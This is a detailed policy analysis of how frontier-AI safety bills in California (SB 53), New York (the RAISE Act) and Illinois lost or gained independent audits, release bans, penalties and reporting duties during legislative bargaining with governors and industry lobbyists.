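The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills will cost the state. Twice a year, after private deliberations, the committee decides which bills in a large batch, known as the suspense file, will advance. The file held 261 bills when the chair, Buffy Wicks, opened the 29 August hearing (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations*, 2025). A bill that the committee holds usually dies without a public vote on its merits, so the committee can block a bill by itself.

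The Assembly Appropriations Committee publishes outcomes with very little explanation, and its *Preliminary Results* (2025) gives bills a line or so each. Another AI bill, SB 7 on automated decisions by employers, passed after the committee removed its appeal process and narrowed employers' obligations. A bill on companion chatbots passed without changes, and a bill to create an AI program at the state's Department of Justice did not get out of committee. The entries for these bills give no reasons and do not name anyone who asked for changes.

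SB 53 emerged that day with amendments that almost certainly removed the audit. In early September, Transformer reported that legislators had removed the audit "last week" and that the bill lacked audits after amendments made "last Friday". The article carries a correction dated Friday, 5 September, so "last Friday" was 29 August. Two later accounts are less clear about the date. San Francisco Public Press calls the removal a last-minute deletion without dating it, and the privacy committee's September analysis lists it together with changes from 5 September.

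The date suggests that the Appropriations Committee played a role, but cost is an unconvincing explanation. Developers would have paid the auditors. The state would only have had to receive summaries, include them in an annual report and occasionally pursue an auditor who broke the rules, and none of this would have begun before 2030.

### The other cuts

Further amendments on 5 September made dozens of deletions and additions. Three days later the Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee (California Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2025). On 11 September, near the end of the session, the members who had approved the audit by 10 votes to 0 let the bill through without it.

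In their analysis for that hearing, published by the California Legislature, the committee's staff listed what had been removed from the bill since July and wrote that the changes served "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the bill as the committee amended it in July with the text that became law.

| | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly, from 2030 | None |
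| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of model weights | Developer must report it | Developer must report it only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model reaches one of the developer's danger thresholds for the first time | Developer must report it | No duty to report |
| Ability to shut down a model | Developer must disclose whether it has this ability | No specific disclosure |
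| Assessments of risk from models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |
| Duty to follow the published plan | "Implement" | "Implement" and "comply with" |
| Maximum civil penalty | From $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | $1 million |

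If Transformer's account is right, the 29 August amendments raised the revenue threshold and removed the audit. The 5 September amendments narrowed the rule on stolen weights. They probably also removed the protection for contractors, since Transformer's article still described it as part of the bill.

In July, the bill's definition of a dangerous capability included a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack." The enacted definition is narrower and covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It may therefore exclude a model that helps a human hacker cause a billion dollars of damage.

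Several of the cuts made to SB 53 on 5 September are hard to defend on the ground that California needed evidence before adopting stricter rules. Reports of stolen weights, of models crossing danger thresholds and of risks inside companies are evidence that a cautious regulator would want when drafting later laws. Woodside told San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks, said such a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag" for the authorities.

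The fall in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million was a smaller concession than it looks. The $10 million figure was never a general limit. The July text had several tiers:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, with 30 days to put a first such violation right;
- up to $100,000 for a knowing violation without such a risk, or an unknowing one with it;
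- up to $1 million for the first knowing violation that created such a risk, and up to $10 million for any later one.

The enacted law sets a single maximum penalty of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. The maximum for a repeat offender's knowing and dangerous violation fell by 90 percent, while the maximum for a first violation of that kind stayed the same. For a late document, the maximum rose a hundredfold and the 30-day grace period was removed. In their September letter, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

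The bill became firmer in one other respect after July, when it gained a duty to comply with the published plan. Without an audit, though, the state will find it hard to learn when a developer has failed to comply. Transformer concluded that enforcement would depend almost entirely on insiders willing to speak up. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see unredacted safety documents, but SB 53 does not.

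### Who took part in the bargain

Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener talked with TechNet. The Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action and Encode sponsored the bill.

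Nobody has explained publicly who asked for which change. Wiener said in an interview on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details after the rush at the end of the session. When the newspaper asked his staff why the bill had been amended and who had made individual edits, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions".

On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The request was for a substitute for state law in general, and the part that Transformer quoted did not mention audits.

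The final bill met a small part of Lehane's request. It allows California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, to recognize a federal law or guidance document that is at least as strict in place of the state's reporting rules. It has no such provision for the European code. The federal provision was added after the July version, but other companies also wanted a single national standard, so OpenAI's letter may have had no effect on the change.

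Anthropic supported the final bill, SB 53. In a letter to the committee, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It also argued that the law would make companies less likely to cut back their safety and disclosure programs under competitive pressure. The bill would mostly formalize what Anthropic and several competitors already did. Both supporters who consider the law reasonable and critics who think it requires little can cite this as evidence.

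The trade groups did not come round. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed five organizations against the bill after the cuts:

- the Business Software Association;
- the Chamber of Progress;
- the Consumer Technology Association;
- the Los Angeles County Business Federation;
- the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

Four more said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further: the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Insights Association and TechNet. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. But the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had certainly read the new text, because they thanked Wiener for it and requested further changes.

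The late cuts to SB 53 did not end the opposition, though they may have softened it. Nine organizations still opposed the bill, compared with 165 that had opposed SB 1047. But opposition to SB 53 was already mild before the committee added audits in July, so the difference from 2024 is probably due more to the new bill's design than to the late cuts.

San Francisco Public Press reports that Wiener counted the lower fines and narrower enforcement powers among his achievements. When the Republican legislator Diane Dixon asked him at the hearing of 11 September how anyone could know that the bill would not stifle innovation, he called it "very light touch". He argued that doing nothing was the greater danger to the industry, because a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction. The Secure AI Project had similarly told the committee in July that the requirements were minimal compared with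 what companies already did voluntarily. Neither Wiener nor his sponsors claimed in these statements that Newsom would have vetoed a bill with audits.

### Whether Newsom would have vetoed the audit

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September. The California Legislature's floor analysis gives 45 to 7, a count from before the roll call was available. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate agreed to the changes by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

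Both votes exceeded two-thirds of the full membership, unlike the Assembly's vote on SB 1047, so the bill had votes to spare. A version with audits could have lost three votes in the Assembly and two in the Senate and still kept the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. These margins are only weak evidence that an override would have succeeded, because members who vote for a bill often refuse to defy a governor of their own party.

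None of the sources discussed here, including the two committee analyses, Transformer and San Francisco Public Press, reports that Newsom or his office threatened to veto SB 53 over audits. His message on SB 1047, as the committee quoted it, contains no complaint about audits. He may have made such a threat privately, since Mebust confirms that the governor's office took part in the discussions but did not tell the newspaper what the office had asked for.

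The indirect evidence is mixed on whether Newsom would have vetoed a bill with an audit. He had already vetoed one, and he had reasons to avoid a fight with the industry. Jim Steyer, who founded the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told the Sacramento Bee that the governor needed technology companies' money. But Newsom's own working group had recommended outside assessment, and polls showed that Californians wanted strong AI laws. The audit would also have cost companies nothing until 2030, three years after Newsom leaves office. If he had vetoed the bill over the audit, he would have rejected the group's main recommendations because of a duty that his successors could delay or repeal.

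The Appropriations Committee, rather than Newsom, may have been the obstacle. The audit requirement was removed the day the committee released the bill, which it could have held back. If the committee made the removal a condition of release, the concession was necessary whatever Newsom thought. But there is no published evidence of that condition either, and Wiener or the governor's office could have arranged the change beforehand and used the committee to carry it out.

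Wiener had good reason to be careful even if nobody threatened a veto. He had already lost one bill, and an audit that began in 2030 added little to the law's value in its first years. Suppose that removing the audit raised the chance of a signature from 80 to 90 percent, and that a second veto would have left him with nothing. Keeping it would then have made sense only if it made the law worth at least one-eighth more. Many sponsors would have dropped it on those terms. The public record supports calling the removal prudent much better than it supports calling it necessary, because the late start date that made the audit easy to give up also gave Newsom little reason to veto the bill over it.

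## New York: the governor's rewrite of the RAISE Act

Nobody has said publicly who asked for which deletion in California, but New York's record is clearer. In December 2025, Governor Hochul sent the RAISE Act's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, a copy of their bill with every line struck out, and people who had read it described it to reporters. The demand to drop the release ban and cut the fines therefore came from Hochul, who could stop the bill. The sponsors had already removed the audit requirement months earlier.

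### How a New York governor can rewrite a bill

New York's constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, or 30 days if the legislature is out of session. It sets no deadline for the legislature to send her the bill. A few days after the RAISE Act passed, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, explained that lawmakers by long custom hold a bill until the governor asks for it, so she can leave a controversial one until the last weeks of the year. The legislature passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, and Hochul waited until 22 December to call for it and veto it.

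The RAISE Act passed on 12 June 2025. Hochul's ten days to act on it began on a Tuesday in December, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, and ran out on 20 December. If she had not acted by the end of the year, the bill would have died by pocket veto, according to Andrews' *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Opponents had six months to campaign, and after a veto the sponsors would have had to start over in January. There is no report that legislative leaders threatened to override a veto, although the Senate had passed the bill almost unanimously.

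The governor can also offer to sign a bill in return for a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that changes the one she signs. She negotiates the changes privately with the sponsors, and the legislature passes them after she has signed. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any previous governor, on roughly one bill in seven.

The legislature was not legally obliged to pass the amendment it had agreed with Hochul. She signed the bill on 19 December, and the June text, with its release ban and fines of up to $30 million, was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. San Francisco Public Press (2026) reports that this text would stand if the amendment failed. Her signature had therefore changed the fallback from no law to the strict law, which legislators could have kept by doing nothing.

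Legislators presumably kept the promise because they need governors to keep accepting such promises. If they broke one, the governor would veto the next disputed bill instead of signing it on trust. MultiState wrote that no legislature had dared to find out what would happen if it broke such a promise. Gounardes's communications director, Billy Richling, told San Francisco Public Press that lawmakers who missed the March deadline would not be "doing our jobs correctly".

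Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, eight days after the original act, including its release ban, should have taken effect under its own terms. There is no report that anyone tried to enforce the original act in that time.

### What the sponsors dropped before the vote

When Bores introduced the bill, he released a memo saying AI companies should have to write a safety plan, have an outside party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks. MultiState later compared this list with the final law. The outside review and the employee protections were removed before the legislature voted.

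The bill did require annual audits at first. The text that the New York State Senate printed on 27 March 2025 would have required every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year, beginning when the law took effect, and to publish the auditor's report with redactions. The auditor would have checked compliance with the statute itself, including the release ban and a duty to have appropriate safeguards, and so would have had to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release. The audit that a California committee added to SB 53 that July was milder, because it would have tested developers only against their own plans.

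The bill went through two rounds of committee amendments, and the audit requirement was gone by the end of the second. It may have survived the first. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced to New York State Assembly* lists the bill number of the first amended version and still describes audits, though the entry may be summarizing the bill as introduced.

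Nobody appears to have given a public reason for removing the audit requirement. Bores said the whistleblower section was dropped because New York's labor law already covered most of the same conduct, but that reason does not apply to audits. Since neither Hochul nor anyone else who could block the bill is known to have objected to the audit requirement, removing it looks at most prudent rather than necessary.

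The sponsors also changed the maximum fines. The March text set them at 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and 15 percent for repeat violations. The June text replaced these with flat limits of $10 million and $30 million. The maximums are the same under both texts for a developer that had spent $200 million, so the change lowered them for developers that had spent more and raised them for those that had spent less. For a developer that had spent $2 billion, the maximum first fine fell from $100 million to $10 million.

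The bill lost two other protections before the vote. One would have required developers to publish a safety protocol before training their first frontier model, and the other would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto customers. The bill kept the release ban and the 72-hour reporting rule.

### Hochul's offer and the final deal

Citing two people who had read the offer, Issie Lapowsky reported in Transformer that Hochul wanted to replace the whole bill with the wording of SB 53, almost unchanged (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*). The American Prospect and Axios gave similar accounts, also from people who had seen the document. Because such negotiations are private, the middle column of the table relies on these reports and on City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

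| | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Hochul's offer, December 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban | Yes | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if there is an imminent risk of death | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| What starts the clock | Learning of an incident, or having reason to believe that one has occurred | An incident has definitely occurred | Determining that an incident has occurred, or having reason to believe so |
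| Events to report | Signs of increased risk, such as stolen model weights, as well as actual harm | Mainly events that have already caused harm | Mainly events that have already caused harm |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million for any violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Size test for the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing power for training | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
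| Distilled models | Included if they cost more than $5 million in computing power | No separate provision | No separate provision |
| New state office | None | None reported | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

The sponsors won back the 72-hour reporting deadline, but only for California's narrower list of events. The June text would have required a developer to tell the state within 72 hours if hackers stole a model's weights and clearly raised the risk of a disaster. The amended law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. San Francisco Public Press found that this change took 12 lines copied from California's law.

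Richling told the newspaper that Gounardes's office had included theft because it considered it a red flag. The article presents the clause as a response to a flaw in California's law, but Gounardes's bill already had the clause in March 2025, before California narrowed its own rule that September.

The switch from training cost to revenue mostly affects young companies. A startup that spends $300 million of investors' money on training and earns $50 million a year would have been a large developer under the June text. Now it doesn't have to publish a framework, and it avoids the law's main fines, which the Attorney General can seek only from large developers. The switch makes little difference for the best-known companies, and MultiState judged that both tests cover the most advanced developers.

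The distillation clause was aimed at companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. Without the clause, a developer can use this method to produce a model with similar abilities while staying below the computing threshold. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that the governor's office had "let China off the hook". The revenue test also makes Chinese AI companies less likely to be covered, since City & State notes that they generally have lower revenues.

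The rewrite broadened the law in one respect. The June text held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm and the person's conduct was a "probable consequence" of those activities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that the amended law drops both tests. It is now enough that the model would contribute materially to the harm.

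The sponsors also obtained two small changes to the wording on safety plans. California asks developers to describe how they "approach" various risks, while New York asks them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" those risks. A company would find it a little harder to satisfy New York's wording with a statement of general intentions.

The sponsors' largest gain was probably the new office. Developers will fund it through fees, and from 2028 it will publish an annual report that may recommend changes to the law. The amending bill printed by the New York State Senate also lets the office make rules and consider further reporting and publication requirements. The office might therefore recover some of the information the sponsors gave up, without another vote in the legislature. This power is hard to read as letting the office ban a release, because the only new requirements mentioned in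 that section of the bill concern information.

### Money and public opinion

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the bill. It prepared a memo opposing the bill in June 2025, as City & State (2025) reported, and later urged New Yorkers to ask Hochul for a veto. Lapowsky puts its spending against AI regulation in the state that year at more than $300,000. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* attributes almost $60,000 of this to Google ads and between $57,000 and $70,000 to Facebook ads over the summer. Alphabet and Meta, the parent companies of Google and Facebook, also concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

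Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), attacked Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Its backers, including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave it more than $100 million. Its affiliate Think Big spent $118,350 against Bores in one week around the time of Hochul's offer, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*.

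Much larger sums followed. By February 2026, the super PAC had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and a group that Anthropic backs was spending $450,000 in his favor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the eve of the June primary, spending on both sides had passed $15 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). That money came too late to influence the December 2025 offer, though the prospect of it might have. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul, but this is only a guess about her motives.

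Hochul was due to face voters in November 2026 and raised money from both sides of the dispute over the bill. Bores co-hosted an event on 3 October that brought her campaign nearly $250,000. San Francisco Public Press reports that Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of the industry group Tech:NYC, helped her raise money in San Francisco, but it gives no total. Sources suggested to The American Prospect that she had let the bill sit on her desk to collect as much as possible from each side. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on government decisions. The only reported total came from the bill's supporters, who did not get the bill they wanted, so the figures cannot show that money bought the outcome.

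The sponsors had public support, but the most quoted figure needs some care. Matthew Shelter (2025), in *NEW POLL*, reported that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act and 8 percent opposed it. His firm, Beacon Research, interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May 2025, before the vote. The article ran as sponsored content and gives neither the exact question nor the name of a client. It reports support of 90 percent among white voters, 97 percent among Black voters and 79 percent among Hispanic voters, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 84 percent unless support was much lower among other voters.

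Shelter describes a bill under which companies would test for catastrophic risks before release and then adopt reasonable safeguards or answer to the Attorney General. The amended law has no general duty to use reasonable safeguards. If poll respondents heard a similar description, they were approving a stronger law than the one New York enacted. The poll suggests that a veto would have been unpopular. It is much weaker evidence that voters would have punished Hochul for signing a milder law under the same name, since few would have noticed the difference.

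### How far Hochul would have gone

Hochul wrote in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This is a fair complaint about the release ban, because the bill never defined an unreasonable risk, but it doesn't explain most of her other changes. A $10 million fine is as specific as a $1 million fine, and the June text used exact dollar figures to define which developers and distilled models it covered.

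The governor gave a better explanation in her public statement on the signing, where she praised the law for creating "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". A governor who wants the same rules as California has a reason to reject any departure from California's text, whether stricter or milder.

That motive would also explain why the offer, according to Lapowsky's sources, went further than Tech:NYC had been pushing for. The sources said the group had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's. Tech:NYC declined to comment. But its representative had told The New York Times that it wanted a bill closer to California's, and Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment after Hochul signed. Both accounts can be true if the group wanted most of SB 53 but not all of it.

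If the sources are right, at least some of Hochul's demands were not meant to satisfy the state's own technology lobby. She may have been listening to more hostile groups, or she may have wanted identical text. Either way, it is harder to argue that industry pressure left her no choice. The sponsors needed her signature whatever her reasons were, so a concession could be necessary for them even if she had no need to ask for it. However, the sources are anonymous and disliked the offer, and Lapowsky doesn't say which passages Tech:NYC preferred.

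Hochul was willing to concede more than she first offered. A source told Lapowsky that the message from her side was "Take it or leave it", and MultiState wrote that she had reportedly threatened a veto. City & State describes an early stalemate in which she treated the proposal as her best offer and legislators could not accept it. Within about ten days, she had agreed to the 72-hour deadline, reporting on reasonable belief and a higher fine for repeat violations. If the sponsors had accepted her opening terms, they would have given up all three unnecessarily.

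She made no concessions on the rest. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that her office had insisted on California's approach, and said, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that". This is better evidence of necessity than anything in the California record, because a sponsor who wanted the stronger text says he argued for it and failed. He has an interest in saying so, since otherwise he would appear to have settled too early. The governor had also already conceded some points, and might have conceded others if the talks had continued.

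The evidence that dropping a provision was necessary is strongest for the release ban, which Hochul's offer removed and the final deal did not restore. It is weaker for the duty to report stolen model weights. That duty would burden a company little, and Hochul had already accepted a stricter reporting deadline than California's, so it is hard to believe she would have vetoed the whole bill over it. But her side did refuse it in negotiation, and nobody outside the talks knows what the sponsors offered in exchange.

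### Whether a near-copy was worth having

Lapowsky argues that a New York copy of SB 53 would have been largely redundant. SB 53 regulates developers, the large ones were already subject to it in California, and the frameworks they publish under it can be read anywhere. A New York copy would mainly have let the state's Attorney General punish violations too. Copying another state's privacy law, by contrast, gives rights to residents who had none. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing a copy of SB 53 and vetoing it.

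If that was right, the public would have lost little from a veto, and Hochul could threaten one more easily. But the sponsors could also refuse her offer, because they would have lost only a duplicate of California's law. She may have given ground because, if they refused, a veto would have left her explaining to voters why she had rejected a popular safety law.

Gounardes and Bores's position changed as the offer improved. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a veto was worth 0 to them, the final deal 1, a deal that also covered stolen weights 1.5, and a deal that kept the release ban 3. Holding out for coverage of stolen weights would then have made sense only if the chance of success was above two-thirds, while holding out for the release ban would have needed a chance of only about one-third. Gounardes and Bores evidently thought their chances were worse than that, or valued the missing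 provisions less.

Both sponsors presented the result as a victory. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they listed the faster reporting, the detailed plans, the higher fine for repeat violations and the new office as protections that California lacked. Gounardes told City & State that New York now had the strongest law in the country. Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was a first step and "not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in the industry claimed it was.

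Gounardes's claim was defensible in December 2025, when the only comparable law was California's. New York's law has higher fines and a regulator that can make rules. But it lacks California's protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, and it takes effect a year later. None of the points the sponsors listed is a binding provision.

The redundancy argument is correct about the opening offer but overstated for the final law. A New York regulatory office with specialist staff may notice a breach that California misses, and New York's law would remain if California's legislature weakened or repealed its own. However, a federal ceiling on state AI laws would remove both states' laws. How much better New York's law is than a veto therefore depends heavily on the New York office, whose powers had not yet taken effect in early December 2026.

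The concessions did not satisfy the most determined opponents. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her amendments but still objected to a growing patchwork of state rules. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the signed law and told The New York Times that similar rules in two large states were good for policy overall, though OpenAI said it would still prefer a single federal standard.

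Gounardes said in January 2026 that he was happy with the outcome of the negotiations but did not consider the matter closed. On 15 May he introduced a bill to bring back annual outside checks. The bill would require each large developer to hire an independent verifier, who would publish a summary of the findings (New York State Senate, 2026). Developers could at first choose any verifier with no financial stake in them. From 2029, they would have to use one accredited by the new state office.

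The 2026 proposal sets stricter rules about who may do the checking than the March 2025 audit clause did. It bars paying verifiers based on their findings, and it lets the office restrict their employees from moving to companies they have checked. But the verifier would mainly assess whether a developer had followed its own framework. The 2025 auditor would also have assessed compliance with the release ban and the duty to have safeguards, neither of which is still in New York's law.

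## Illinois and Utah in 2026: audits enacted, disclosure rejected

In May 2026, Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to require annual independent audits, a requirement California had cut from SB 53 the summer before. Two months earlier, a Republican's Utah bill had died without a final vote, although it required little more than published plans and incident reports. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every state faced the same limit on what it could enact.

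### How the Illinois audit works

Large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet that definition, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

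This test of independence is fairly narrow. It does not limit how many years a developer may keep the same auditor or stop the auditor's staff from taking jobs at the developer. Gounardes's pending bill in New York would let the state restrict such moves.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and keep them confidential, and it may restrict copying and note-taking. The clause covers "materials" and does not mention access to the models. An auditor could argue that checking a promise about a safeguard requires testing the model, but a developer could dispute that.

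The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires the developer to publish and follow its framework, review it yearly, issue a report with each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements. This scope is narrower than *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests when it describes the audit as covering the act's obligations generally. The duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would examine how a developer handles incidents only to the extent that its framework makes promises about them.

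The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The auditor lists the people who took part, their conflicts of interest, the audit method and the kinds of information reviewed.

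Only the developer is certain to have the full report, and it must keep a copy for five years beyond the life of the model. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the redacted version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. Officials who ask for the report receive it with the same kinds of redactions. The audit clause gives them no right to an unredacted copy, but the act exempts any such copy in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit.

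A developer that skips the audit faces the act's ordinary civil penalty. A critical report carries no penalty of its own and does not stop a release, but it can have an indirect legal effect if it contains evidence that the developer broke its own framework. The duty to have a framework also starts in January 2028, and the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late that year or in 2029.

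The audit does not assess whether the developer's plan is good enough. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, made this point at the signing (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

A related problem is that some promises are too vague to audit meaningfully. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the example of a published framework in which a company says it "may also solicit external expert input". The clause California deleted would have required the auditor to report any part of a plan too vague to check. Illinois has no such requirement, so a developer that wants a clean report has some reason to promise less and use vaguer wording.

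### How the bill passed

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, revived a bill that had been idle since April 2025 and replaced its entire text on 11 May 2026. A committee endorsed the new text 13–0 two days later. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill 52–5 on 21 May and the House 110–0 on 27 May. Opponents had 16 days between the first version with this audit clause and the last floor vote, compared with the six months they had to lobby Hochul in New York.

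*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill. Trade groups opposed it. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress called the audit premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety.

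Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network argued that audits would be costly for startups with few or no lawyers. The duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but Kudon anticipated this objection, saying that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. More companies may cross the threshold, but a company with that much revenue can afford a lawyer.

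The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, made the better objection that nothing in the first version, as he read it, would stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which contains that version, supports his reading, since it required a "third party" and "best practices" but set no test of competence or financial independence. Most of the changes in the table come from the Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Edly-Allen filed on 19 May.

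| | First version, 11 May 2026 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Start of audits | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who may audit | Any third party | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, and the reverse |
| Faults the report must describe | Any instance of noncompliance the auditor identifies | Material deviations |
| Limits the developer may impose on the auditor | None stated | On-site review, restrictions on notes and copies, confidentiality |
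| Redactions in the copy that officials can request | Only those that federal law requires | Also trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security |
| Deadline for publishing the report | None | 30 days |
| Federal rules as a substitute | For incident reporting only | For the whole act, if the federal rules also require audits |

Schweikert reports that the amendments drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but does not say which request led to which change. The test for who may audit was clearly a response to Curran. By 27 May, he and the House Republican leader, Tony McCombie, had become chief co-sponsors. Only five senators, all Republicans, had voted no. TechNet repeated its objection after the changes.

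Some of the amendments strengthened the audit, since an auditor with a stake in the developer would have been of little use. The state's loss of access to a nearly complete report weakened it, and is probably the most serious concession. That concession may not have been needed, because the stricter version had passed its committee unanimously and the final bill passed by wide margins. But committee members often advance a bill they expect to change, and the concessions may be why the later votes were so lopsided.

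Even in Illinois, people disagree about how much was possible. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that the bill built on approaches lawmakers "believed were politically achievable". He considered its requirements modest for the scale of the technology.

### Why Illinois could enact an audit

California's audit clause would have taken effect in 2030, more than four years after Newsom signed SB 53, while Illinois gave developers about 18 months. Both clauses call for a yearly check that developers are following the plans they wrote, so Illinois enacted a similar duty with a much earlier start. Excessive burden on developers is therefore a poor explanation for why California's clause failed.

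Another obvious explanation for the difference between Illinois and California is that they had different governors. JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July and, in Dougherty's account, said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profited from having no regulation. Neither Dougherty nor Schweikert reports any bargaining over his signature. He also had less power to block the bill than Newsom had over SB 1047. Illinois legislators can override a veto with three-fifths of each house (36 senators and 71 representatives), and far more than that had voted for the bill. Pritzker's views would explain the difference if Newsom stopped the California audit, but the public record does not establish that he did.

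Companies had also come to want similar laws across states. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead with "aligned frameworks" and set a national direction. Lawmakers estimated that the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market.

OpenAI probably accepted the audit because it added little cost. A developer that already has to write and follow a framework for California needs to pay only for the audit in Illinois. Fighting the bill over that expense would have risked the state-led standard OpenAI wanted. The wish for a common pattern explains why OpenAI might support an Illinois law, but not why it would accept an annual audit, which breaks the pattern. Kudon complained about this break, saying he had expected three states to follow the same framework. Anthropic could also influence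 the details, since its requests were among those that went into the amendments.

Federal inaction gave Illinois legislators a reason to act. Edly-Allen said at the signing that Illinois was not willing to wait for Congress, and Levi and colleagues point out that the legislators acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) observes that Illinois, unlike California and New York, will accept federal rules in place of its own only if they include independent audits. But California faced the same federal inaction, so that inaction does little to explain why the Illinois law included an audit requirement.

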